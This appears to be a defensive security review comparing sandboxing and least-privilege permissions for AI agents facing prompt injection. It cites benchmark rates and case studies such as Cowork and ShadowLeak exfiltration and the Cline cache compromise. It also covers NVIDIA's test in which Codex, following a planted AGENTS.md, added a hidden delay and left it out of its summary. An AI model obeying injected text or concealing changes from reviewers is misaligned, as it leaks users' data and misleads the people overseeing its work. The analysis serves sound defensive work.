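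All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke depend on a model or a detector recognising an attack. None of them works by removing a tool, so the results aren't evidence against the permission limits that the access view recommends. They matter more for designs that combine such limits with a model's judgement. Progent relies on a model to write its rules, and AgenTRIM uses one to check high-risk calls, so a determined attacker might do better against them than AgentDojo's fixed attacks did.

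### Are local models easier to fool?

Moving a model from a server to a laptop shouldn't change how it responds to an injection if the model and its settings stay the same. But people who run models locally often have to choose smaller ones, which Brave suspects are easier to fool.

Some results fit this suspicion. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that a model uses to write compliance paperwork. Three open models small enough to run on a good laptop, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), followed 83.8% to 89.7% of the injections. GPT-4o followed 55.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 followed 10.7%. Sonnet 5 is much newer than the small models, so its advantage may have as much to do with age as with size. But GPT-4o is about as old as the small models and still followed considerably fewer injections.

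The gap is smaller among current models. In *AutoPI* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded in 10.4% of AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model the researchers ran locally, and in 4.1% against Haiku 5.5, a hosted one. The paper also cites a rate of 30.7% for GPT-4o-mini from another team's test. The set-ups differed, but a good local model today probably resists these attacks better than a popular hosted model did two years ago.

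Large open models do better still. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) includes AgentDojo tests with attacks whose goals are unrelated to the user's request. First attempts succeeded 0.7% to 2.2% of the time against three open models, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, and 0% to 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The three open models are probably too large for an ordinary laptop, but a company could run them on its own servers.

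Size doesn't reliably predict resistance, either. *RIPA* (2026) tested models that control robots. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed every type of injection in all 100 runs, while a model with 8 billion never followed the type that openly told it to override its instructions. The smaller model had no such success against injections that imitated the structure of its input. The paper notes that the models also differed in family and training, so the result shows only that size alone doesn't make a model robust.

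A developer's training seems to affect a model's resistance to prompt injection more than the model's size does. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak link between general ability and resistance, which was not statistically significant with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. Within a family, the more capable model tends to be more robust. Attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, and the three GPT-5.6 models in the table above follow the same pattern. But Claude Sonnet 5 resisted browser attacks much better than the more capable Mythos 5.

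Running a model locally can also affect how often injections succeed, because a hosted product may include safeguards around the model. Anthropic's products use probes that check tool results for injections before the model acts on them. In coding tests, these probes cut the injection success rate for Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. Anyone who runs an open model has to add a similar check themselves.

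Attackers can usually download any model that users can download, and practise against their own copy without anyone noticing. This could be an advantage, because attacks developed on weak models often fail on strong ones. In Dziemian and colleagues' tests, none of the attacks that succeeded on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore does best to practise on the model they want to fool. But attackers would have the same opportunity if a company ran an open model in the cloud, so the disadvantage comes from using an open model rather than from where it runs.

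### Do more tools make a model easier to fool?

Giving an agent more tools might make it more likely to follow an injection. A long list of tools gives the model more to keep track of, and it gives the attacker more actions that could look like part of the agent's task.

To test this, researchers could give one model the same poisoned text and the same harmful tool, and vary only the number of other tools. The narrower-permission experiments described earlier don't do this because they also remove or block the tool the attacker needs.

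The closest evidence comes from tests that compare kinds of agent. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents with specialised tools, such as those for shopping or health care, 3.13% against agents that operated a screen and 2.51% against coding agents. The coding agents had the lowest rate even though they could run commands, which suggests that powerful tools don't make models easier to fool. However, the tasks and the attackers' goals also differed, and the researchers suspect that the coding scenarios looked more like the models' safety training. The order also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when it operated a screen, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded.

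Anthropic's July system card also separates the kinds of agent. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning turned on:

| Model | Coding, without → with probes | Operating a screen, without → with probes | Browsing, without safeguards → with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |
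| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |

The columns aren't comparable because the attackers differed, although browsing looks the most dangerous for three of the four models. In coding, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models. In the screen tests, the attacker optimised directly against the test cases. Professional testers produced the browser attacks, and Anthropic chose environments in which the model was certain to see them, so the browser figures exclude any effect of access on how often injections reach the model.

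The zeros in the last column, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, depend on auto mode. This mode supplements the probes that check incoming text with a classifier that can block the agent's actions. Without the probes and the classifier, at least one attack succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the screen tests, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario, so the overall rate of 0.54% means that about 15 attempts succeeded. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 tasks, also reports that attack success varied substantially by task.

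An injection's success may depend partly on how closely the attacker's goal resembles the user's. *On Task, Off Track* compared unrelated goals with goals close to the user's task, counting only cases in which the injection had reached the model. On AgentDojo, attacks with unrelated goals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8% of the time on the first attempt. When the attacker wanted an incorrect result close to what the user had asked for, the rate was 13.7% on the first attempt and 32.4% within three attempts. For Claude Opus 5, the first-attempt rate rose from 0.7% to 3.4%. Goals that were close to the user's task but openly harmful succeeded less often, 2.1% of the time for Sol and 1.4% for Opus 5.

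This supports Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument that an attacker can make a forbidden action look proper in context. It also suggests that the number of tools may matter less than what the agent normally does with them. An agent that has 50 tools but never handles money might well refuse a sudden request to pay someone, while an agent whose only tool pays invoices makes payments routinely, so an attacker only has to change the account number.

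## What a sandbox leaves unprotected

A sandbox is meant to limit the damage from an injection and doesn't make the model refuse it, so the fair test is an attack that has already fooled the model. In several recorded attacks of this kind, the agent ran inside a virtual machine, on a vendor's servers or on a short-lived build machine. Researchers staged nearly all of them, so they show which boundaries can fail but not how often attackers succeed.

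### The Cowork file upload

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. The testers gave Cowork a folder of confidential property records. They then uploaded a document of the kind people share online to teach Claude a task, and asked Cowork to use it to analyse the records. The document contained an injection in text too small and faint to notice. Without needing the user's approval at any step, Claude followed the injection and uploaded the largest file in the folder, a loan estimate with partial social security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account.

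This test used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records by the same route.

Anthropic says "the sandbox worked perfectly", even though the data got out. The virtual machine kept Claude's code away from the rest of the disk and the user's passwords. The network rules blocked almost every outside address, so Claude couldn't have sent the file straight to the attacker's server. But the allowlist had to include Anthropic's own interface, so the proxy let the upload through.

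The attack used two privileges, reading the shared folder and contacting Anthropic. It didn't need the user's credentials, because the attacker had put a key to their own account in the document, so a proxy that hides the user's credentials from the agent wouldn't have helped.

Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function reachable at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. The entry for its own interface had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, including an attacker's.

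The fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's interface. It passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic put the check there because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other program. But because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, it would presumably fail if the agent took full control of the operating system there. Anthropic says that only two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms would survive this.

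Anthropic also argues that defences in the model couldn't have helped, because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. That is convincing for the phishing test described earlier, where the user pasted in the attacker's instructions, but less so here. The user had asked for an analysis, and Claude sent out a file using a key it had found in a downloaded document. A second model that compared the action with the request might well have flagged the mismatch. It would still have missed some attempts, so changing the proxy was the better fix.

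According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. The same open address was more dangerous in Cowork because the agent could read a folder on the user's computer.

Other companies have had similar trouble with approved addresses. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025) describes two cases. The browser tool in Antigravity, Google's coding program, could by default visit only sites on a list, but the list included a service where anyone can set up an address and read whatever is sent there. Salesforce's Agentforce still allowed a domain whose registration had lapsed, and researchers who registered it received customers' data. Salesforce corrected its list and restricted the links its agent could produce, and Google listed data theft in Antigravity as a known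 issue it was working on.

Whoever writes an allowlist therefore has to consider who can receive data at each address, as well as whether the company is trustworthy. They have to check again who can receive data when a domain changes hands or a service adds a feature. An agent could leak data through any service where strangers can open accounts, unless the proxy also checks whose account the agent is using.

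### Mail that left from OpenAI's servers

Running an agent on a vendor's servers keeps it from damaging the user's laptop, but it did not protect against the attack described in Radware's *ShadowLeak*. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes gathering material for a report. Users could connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web in the same task.

Radware, a security company, sent an email with hidden instructions to a user's mailbox. The user then asked Deep Research to study the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read the attacker's email along with a genuine one from the HR department. Its browsing tool then opened a URL on the attacker's server and included the employee's name and home address in the request. The user didn't click on anything and saw no sign of the leak.

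All of this happened on OpenAI's servers. The agent ran nothing on the user's machine, so the boundary between the servers and the machine held, but the data was in a mailbox that the user had connected. The agent used two privileges, reading Gmail and opening web pages. Together with the attacker's email, these make up Willison's lethal trifecta.

The remote location also made the theft harder to detect. A company can monitor its employees' computers, browsers and network traffic, but this request passed through none of them. In earlier attacks of this kind, the data left when the user's own app displayed an image from an outside address, and vendors often limited which addresses could supply images. Radware found no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research could open.

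ShadowLeak provides good evidence against relying on a remote location for protection, but little evidence about strict egress controls, which Radware didn't encounter. A short allowlist would have stopped the request, along with most of the research, since the agent's job was to browse the open web. Meta's suggestion of browsing first and cutting the connection before opening private data fits this product better.

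Radware reports that the final version of its email succeeded every time, but doesn't say how many times it tried. Several earlier versions failed because the agent refused or its tools blocked the address. The reported success rate therefore applies to one refined attack on a 2025 product. Radware expects the same method to work through other connectors, such as Outlook, Google Drive and Teams, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

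OpenAI has fixed the flaw. Radware reported it on 18 June 2025 and found it fixed in early August, and OpenAI marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware's advisory *ShadowLeak* (2025), published on 18 September, states that OpenAI confirmed the flaw. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix.

A connected account can give an attacker both data and a way to send it out. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork acts with the user's Microsoft permissions. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an injection that led the agent to leak financial and personal data, because the product approved some emails and Teams messages automatically. The attack often succeeded even with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. Such an attack may also leave little evidence. Anthropic warns that when a hijacked agent sends data out through a tool it is allowed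 to use, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

### The Cline release

Software projects use automated build systems to test and publish their code. These systems often run each job on a temporary machine, which seems like a good place for an agent that reads strangers' messages.

In December 2025, Cline, an open-source coding tool, added a job in which Claude read and answered new GitHub issues, which are bug reports or requests that anyone with a GitHub account could file. The agent could run shell commands, so an injection in an issue's title could make it run the attacker's code.

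According to Cline's own account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the job ran on a temporary machine, and its limited GitHub permissions let it read the project's code and write on issues but not change the code. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, found that the only valuable secret the job could access directly was a key for Anthropic's service.

These limits did protect the source code, in which Cline found no unauthorised changes. The weak point was the cache, where build jobs store files to save time on later runs. The issue job shared it with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the issue job could plant files in the cache, and the nightly job, which held the publishing credentials, would load them and run the attacker's code.

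Separating test versions from normal ones didn't help Cline either. Two of the three services that distribute Cline tie credentials to the publisher, and the third ties them to a package, which Cline used for both kinds of release. As Khan points out, anyone who stole the credentials for the nightly test versions could publish to all users of Cline, which had recently celebrated five million installs.

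The Hacker News (2026) blames excessive permissions, whereas Rizwan calls the job's permissions limited. Both descriptions are fair, because the job's GitHub token allowed little, but the shell let an attacker use anything the machine could reach, including the cache. Destroying sandboxes regularly, as NVIDIA advises, wouldn't have been enough, because the cache remained after Cline's temporary machine was gone.

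Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply. When he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program, so the exposed token still worked. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of the program, which stayed up for about eight hours.

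That version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' machines without their consent. It contained no malicious code, and the editor extensions that people had worried about most were unaffected. Someone could have used the same credential to distribute something much worse.

No one disputes that the token was stolen, but how the theft began is less certain. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he considers the issue job the most obvious entry point, though he isn't sure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise says that the actor "reportedly" used prompt injection. Cline attributes the incident to the flaw.

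Cline has since stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. It has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with short-lived ones and now tests that cancelled credentials no longer work. Rizwan aptly compares the original set-up to giving every GitHub user a shell. Running the agent on a temporary machine was not enough because, although the machine contained the agent's commands, it shared files with a job that had far more authority.

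### Three vendors' default workflows

Cline had configured its job badly, but coding agents can also be vulnerable in the configurations that their vendors ship or recommend. Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with such configurations in the vendors' own repositories, and found ways to exploit all three. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported the findings in July 2026, and Meged presented the details at the Black Hat security conference in August.

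| Agent | Protection already in place | What got through | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's GitHub workflow | Dozens of checks on the agent's actions | Secrets held on the build machine | Several patches and bounties; a public vulnerability entry |
| Gemini CLI | Restricted commands and an environment meant to be free of secrets | Credentials, because the harness didn't enforce a restriction when the command ran | Top severity rating, 10.0; new trust rules for unattended runs |
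| Codex | Sandbox with protected file locations | Instructions saved in one stage, which a more privileged stage then trusted | Separate, isolated jobs; a warning that the instruction file is untrusted |

Meged calls prompt injection the delivery mechanism and locates the flaws in the harness. In these flaws, one part of the harness approves an action as safe, and a later part relies on that approval in a setting where the action is no longer safe. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless on a private machine, but it publishes the file if the harness then posts the result on a public page.

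Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to block every way secrets can leak. Each time Anthropic patched a problem Meged had reported, he found another. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that secrets still leaked after Anthropic removed the agent's shell access. Meged's last method didn't need a connection to an attacker's server. Throughout, the agent could still reach the secrets. According to Anthropic's own analysis, quoted by SecurityBrief US, the exposure could include the job's repository token and any other secrets the workflow supplied.

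This supports the access view, since an agent can't leak a secret it can't access. OpenAI's fix, however, supports the environment view, because it moved Codex's two stages from a shared workspace into separate jobs so that an attacker who influenced the first couldn't leave instructions for the second. A defender may need both kinds of fix in a build system.

Novee sells automated security testing and has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the vendors' responses confirm that the flaws were real. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), a copy of Google's April advisory, warns that the new trust rules may break existing workflows, a risk Google would hardly have accepted for a minor problem. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) confirms that all three vendors released mitigations.

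A vendor's fix may not reach every project that copied the old design. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes earlier attacks in which Claude's and Gemini's build agents posted credentials in public GitHub comments. A network rule wouldn't have stopped those attacks, because posting comments was part of the agents' job.

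### Harm inside the finished work

In all the cases so far, a secret got out, but an attacker may instead want to put something in. A coding agent produces code for people to use elsewhere, so a sandbox has to let that code leave.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's red team tested this with OpenAI's Codex. Developers use a file called AGENTS.md to give coding agents instructions about a project, and agents treat it as trusted. The team wrote a small program that printed a greeting and a malicious software library that the program depended on. The user asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in a fresh isolated environment with the agent's internet access turned off.

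During the build, the library's code wrote its own AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the instructions in it and added a five-minute delay to the program. Codex also left the delay out of its description of the work and added a code comment asking any AI model that summarised the change not to mention the delay.

The isolation protected the developer's computer, and with the internet off the agent had no direct way to send data to an attacker. But the agent could do this damage without a network connection, because it used the one privilege it was certain to have, proposing changes to the project's code. Once a developer accepts a change, the new code runs wherever the project runs, with whatever access the finished program has. A delay is mostly a nuisance, but an attacker could ask for a less visible change.

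OpenAI replied that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, a malicious library that a project already uses. This is largely right, because the attacker's library was already part of the program and could have caused the delay without Codex. NVIDIA accepts that the attack requires a compromised dependency.

The agent still adds some risk, because the library's instructions led it to change the project's own code, and that change would remain after the developer removed the library. A reviewer who relied on the agent's summary would also have no reason to look for the change. NVIDIA reports a single demonstration and no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how reliably. OpenAI's reply applies only to attacks that begin with a malicious library. An injection in a bug report could aim for the same result without its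 author first getting code into the project.

NVIDIA recommends three protections other than a sandbox: fixing the exact version of each library, watching for unexpected changes to instruction files, and using a separate agent to review the code. The most useful check is probably for a person or program to compare the request with the full list of changes, without relying on the agent's own summary. This could reveal, for example, that the agent added a delay to the code when the request was only to change a greeting.

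Likewise, an agent that summarises contracts could leave out a clause, and one that compares suppliers could recommend the attacker. The harm occurs when somebody acts on the result, which may be long after the sandbox is gone.

### What outlasts the session

Some injections are meant to take effect in the agent's next session. Anthropic expects this risk to grow because agents keep more and more between sessions, including memories, project instructions, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled tasks. Destroying a sandbox removes only what was stored inside it. If the harness saves the agent's memory elsewhere and loads it into the next sandbox, any injection in that memory is loaded too. Cline's cache and the instruction file in OpenAI's workflow caused problems in much the same way.

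The table assumes a correctly configured sandbox that limits access to both files and the network. Isolation software can have flaws that let a program escape, so a "stops" entry in the table is not a guarantee.

| Harm | Effect of a sandbox | What decides the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the host machine | Stops it outside the shared folders | Which folders the agent may change |
| Theft of local files | Limits it to files the agent can read | Which folders the user shares, and whether any exit is open |
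| Misuse of connected accounts | Leaves it untouched | What each connector permits, and which actions need approval |
| Leaks through approved services | Leaves them untouched if it checks only the address | Whether a proxy also checks the account and the type of request |
| Corrupted output | Leaves it untouched | Whether anyone checks the work independently before using it |
| Lasting changes to memory | Limits them if the memory is inside the sandbox and disappears with it | What the harness saves elsewhere and loads again |

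## When the place of execution sets what an agent can reach

Where an agent runs and what it can access are hard to separate on an ordinary laptop, which holds the owner's files, saved keys and a browser already logged in to many services. An agent running there under the owner's account can usually use all of these. If the owner moves the agent to an empty machine, it loses that access even though nobody has changed a permission.

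The best objection to treating location and access as rival explanations is that where an agent runs can determine what it can reach. If isolated agents turn out to cause less harm, the reason may be the isolation itself, or it may be that they had access to less.

### Authority that comes with the machine

When a program tries to open a file, a desktop operating system mostly checks which user's account the program runs under and gives much less weight to the program's purpose. This works fairly well for a word processor, whose developer decided in advance what it would open. But an agent decides what to open partly from text it has just read, and that text may come from an attacker.

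An agent's privilege therefore has two parts:

privilege = what someone granted for the task + what the agent inherits from its machine.

The second part is its ambient authority, such as the keys and sessions already on the laptop. A user who authorises a mail connector sees a list of what the connector may do, but no screen lists these keys and sessions.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, propose a rough measure of the total:

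privilege = α × |C| + β × log(|A| + 1)

Here |C| is the number of credentials the agent can reach, |A| is the number of kinds of action it can take, and α and β are weights. Credentials stored on the host count towards C. If a user grants an agent two tokens and runs it on a laptop that holds 12 more, |C| is 14 and the first term is seven times as large as the user might think. The measure gives a calendar token the same weight as a payments key, so it is better at showing where privilege comes from than how much damage that privilege could do.

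Cloud machines have ambient authority too. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, published in May 2026, Hardik Goel of Microsoft analyses three agents that run in the cloud. The first is a coding agent in a container whose environment variables contain keys, so every command it runs can read them. The second triggers a company's build pipelines. Its own container may be well isolated, but the pipelines can hold production credentials, so the agent can trigger actions it couldn't take directly. The third answers developers' questions using credentials that cover the whole company, so users can get code through it that they aren't allowed to open themselves.

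Goel also ran a small experiment with GPT-5.1 and five tools. He tested four risks with ten runs each before and after a countermeasure, for 80 runs in all:

| Risk | Countermeasure | Unsafe runs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Using a more powerful tool than the task needs | Tool allowlist | 40% → 0% |
| Following instructions planted in a project's files | Content filter | 90% → 50% |
| Reading secrets from the environment | Removing the secrets | 100% → 0% |
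| Running a pipeline script that leaks secrets | Policy check | 100% → 0% |

Ten runs are too few to estimate a rate, since a true unsafe rate of about 26% would still produce no unsafe runs in ten about 5% of the time. The result in the third row needs less statistical support than the others because the agent had no secrets left to leak. It is also the most relevant result here, because Goel removed the ambient authority without moving the agent to another kind of machine, and the agent still completed its task every time.

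### OpenClaw and Microsoft's two requirements

OpenClaw is a clear example of the problem. It is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* describes how it browses the web, manages files, runs scripts and checks the user's inbox on a schedule. The user chooses the model, which can run locally or on a vendor's servers. Users can also add skills, which are packages of instructions and code. Many skills come from a public registry called ClawHub.

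According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), OpenClaw typically runs with all the privileges of the user who started it, and its main session has no sandbox by default. It can also change its own code and settings, so an injection could in theory get it to switch off its security features.

Users don't always realise how much an agent can reach from the machine it runs on. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) quotes someone who connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram on a PC and then found it sending messages on Instagram. Nobody has verified the report, and it doesn't explain how the agent got in, though a browser already logged in to Instagram would be enough.

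In February 2026, Microsoft advised that OpenClaw is unsuitable for a standard personal or company workstation because the program "inherits the trust (and risk) of the machine and the identities it can use". Microsoft says an organisation that still wants to try OpenClaw should both run it on a dedicated virtual machine or separate physical computer and give it its own accounts, with few privileges and no sensitive data.

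The machine is separate because OpenClaw downloads and runs other people's code. A malicious skill, or an injection that leads the agent to fetch one, can compromise the whole computer. If that computer is used for nothing else, the organisation can wipe it without losing anyone's work.

Running the agent on a separate machine does not protect the accounts it is authorised to use. An attacker who controls the agent can act through those accounts' ordinary interfaces, and Microsoft warns that this often looks like normal automation. Giving the agent dedicated accounts limits what the attacker can find in them, and the organisation can replace their credentials regularly without locking anyone out.

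Microsoft sells products for many of the other controls it lists, such as monitoring, but neither requirement depends on buying them. OpenClaw users give each other similar advice. Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 security suggestions from Reddit comments, of which 27% concerned least privilege and 17% isolation. These percentages don't measure whether the advice works.

Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the other. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, ran OpenClaw on a rented Amazon server and gave it working credentials for an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The server was separate from anyone's laptop, but the agent could still send mail and transfer money. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) comes closer to Microsoft's advice. It ran each OpenClaw agent on an isolated cloud machine, with an unrestricted shell and its own email account. Those agents had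 very powerful tools but could reach much less of anyone's private information.

### One assistant in four deployments

Suppose an accountant uses an assistant like OpenClaw to sort her email, keep her calendar and file invoices in cloud storage. A poisoned email arrives, the model follows it, and no sandbox, egress control or approval step gets in the way. What the attacker can reach depends on the deployment:

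| Within reach of the email | Daily laptop, main accounts | Separate machine, main accounts | Separate machine, dedicated accounts | Vendor's cloud, connectors to main accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her mailbox, calendar and cloud storage | Yes | Yes | Only what she forwards or shares | Yes, as far as each connector permits |
| Sending email in her name | Yes | Yes | No, only from the assistant's address | Yes, if the connector can send |
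| Client files saved only on the laptop | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keys and browser sessions | All those on the laptop | Only those she set up on that machine | Only the assistant's own | None of the laptop's |
| Other devices on her office network | Yes | Yes, if the machine is on that network | Yes, if the machine is on that network | No |
| The assistant's saved memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the vendor keeps one |

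The second deployment uses the same main accounts as the first but runs on a different machine, so the attacker can no longer reach the client files, saved keys or browser sessions. The third keeps that machine, and the change in accounts removes the attacker's access to the mailbox and cloud storage and the ability to write to clients as the accountant.

The second and fourth deployments expose the user's accounts in nearly the same way, even though one is a box under the desk and the other is a vendor's service. An attacker can read the same mail in both, unless the connector has narrower access than she gave the box. Her mailbox can also give the attacker a way into other services, because many of them send password-reset links there.

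Dedicated accounts also affect how often attacks arrive. In the third deployment, a stranger's email to the accountant reaches the assistant only if she forwards it. However, an attacker who learns the assistant's own address can write to it directly.

The table leaves out a fifth combination, the daily laptop with dedicated accounts. It protects her poorly, though it is tempting because it needs no second machine. The assistant has its own mailbox, but the browser on the same laptop is still logged in to hers.

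Suppose an attacker could do $40,000 of harm with the files and keys on the laptop, $60,000 with the user's main accounts, and $5,000 with the assistant's own accounts. Suppose also that the laptop's browser sessions would let the attacker do $50,000 of that $60,000 even if the user had never connected her main accounts to the assistant.

| Harm from one hijack | Main accounts | Dedicated accounts |
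|---|---|---|
| Daily laptop | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Separate machine | $60,000 | $5,000 |

Giving the assistant its own accounts saves $5,000 on the laptop and $55,000 on the separate machine. Moving it to the separate machine saves $40,000 if it keeps the main accounts and $90,000 if it has its own. The protection therefore can't be divided into fixed shares for location and access, because each measure saves more once the other is in place. This is a good argument for Microsoft's insistence on both. It also means that isolation is part of least privilege, because removing an agent's permissions one by one achieves little if it can regain them through the machine it runs on.

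The safest deployment is also the least useful, because an assistant that can't see the accountant's mailbox can't sort it. Microsoft's advice suits an organisation that is evaluating OpenClaw, but many people who want a daily assistant will connect their main accounts anyway. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and expects the answer may be a blend. Local Cowork sessions already work somewhat like this. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a limited token for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own credentials.

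*SideKernel* (2026) describes a virtual machine for coding agents on Macs that trades some separation for convenience. It shares the host's Claude Code login and inherits its skills and plugins, so the user has almost nothing to set up. The agent's code runs in a separate machine, but the agent is still logged in as the same user.

### What else changes with the location

Some effects of location would remain even if every deployment had the same accounts and files.

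An agent's reach can depend on its machine's position on a network. Office printers, file servers and internal websites often accept connections from any machine on the same network, so an agent running on an office machine can try connecting to them without a password. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) includes exploring an internal network among its 13 categories of attack. This could also be called access, since it adds to what the agent can do, but it comes from the network rather than from an account.

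A rented server keeps an agent off the office network but may expose it to the whole internet. TechRadar rates the isolation of such servers "very high", above that of a spare Mac Mini, and names public exposure as their main risk. It also reports that researchers in early 2026 found nearly a thousand OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach without logging in. An attacker who finds one doesn't need a poisoned email. Blocking incoming connections solves that problem but doesn't stop data from leaving. The firewall on the *LivePI* server, for example, refused incoming connections by default and allowed outgoing ones.

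Location also affects what survives from one session to the next, though less than one might expect, because most users will want to keep the text files that hold OpenClaw's memory even if the machine is disposable. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tests this by delivering an injection in one session and starting the next in a fresh container, with a new OpenClaw process and no record of the conversation. Only the saved workspace carries over, so any later effect of the injection must come from those files. Microsoft advises backing up the workspace and rebuilding the machine regularly, but the backup may contain the injection. Microsoft partly addresses this by telling organisations to review the saved instructions for unexpected changes.

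Security software on the user's computer doesn't detect what happens in Cowork's virtual machine, and it didn't detect the ShadowLeak theft. But a company that runs an agent on a separate machine it owns can install monitoring inside that machine, as Microsoft recommends. The company may find an attack there more easily than on a laptop in daily use, where the agent's activity is mixed with the user's.

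Who has to respond to an attack depends on who runs the agent. Microsoft tells organisations hosting their own agents that they "are responsible for the blast radius". They have to isolate the machine, replace the credentials, check which apps have permission to use their accounts and rebuild. A vendor that hosts the agent can repair it for every customer at once, as OpenAI did after ShadowLeak. The customer still has to find out what data left the mailbox and disconnect the account.

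The last difference, according to Anthropic, is that a remote tool, unlike a local one, can change after a company has approved it. For this reason, Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. It advises treating any other connectors as untrusted and trying them first on fake data.

That doesn't make local tools safer overall. A local tool runs on the user's machine and may be able to use any access the machine already has, while a remote one receives only what the agent sends it or what the user has authorised. Cowork's local tool servers once ran inside its virtual machine, but Anthropic moved them out, partly because some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Keeping a tool at a fixed version also protects users only if the version they chose was safe. The security company Bitdefender found that around 20% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious, according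 to TechRadar.

### NVIDIA's four recurring failures

Testing by NVIDIA's red team provides evidence on whether real deployments fail through access or through environment. In the six months of testing it described in July 2026, the team usually found the same four weaknesses in the agents it exploited.

| Failure | What the testers could do | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No control over who can use the agent | Use an agent that held one person's credentials, because anyone on the internal network could talk to it | Access |
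| Tools that can run any code | Run their own commands on the agent's machine | Both: the tool is a privilege, and the machine determines what the code can reach |
| No egress controls | Send data out and connect directly to the agent's machine | Environment |
| Secrets in plain text | Collect tokens from files, command histories and environment variables | Both: the agent could read the secrets because they were on its machine |

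Only two of the four fall clearly on one side. The second also shows how hard it is to remove a privilege completely, because an agent with no command-line tool may, according to NVIDIA, still get code to run through the files it can write.

The fourth failure comes from storing secrets in environment variables. Developers do this to keep them off the disk, which is reasonable when only their own code runs in the container, but not once an agent can run commands there. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a separate secrets manager and, when a task needs one, issuing a short-lived token with narrow permissions. This changes both where the secret is stored and what the agent can do with it.

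The testers mostly talked to the agents directly, often claiming to be administrators or to be debugging something. Their results are therefore better evidence about people who can message an agent than about text hidden in an email. NVIDIA also doesn't report how often each failure occurred. The first failure would matter less for an assistant with one owner, which is the only arrangement OpenClaw supports. OpenClaw's *Security* page says that people who don't trust one another should have separate installations with separate credentials, ideally under different operating-system users or on different machines. Microsoft also asks for both kinds of separation.

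### An experiment that would separate the two

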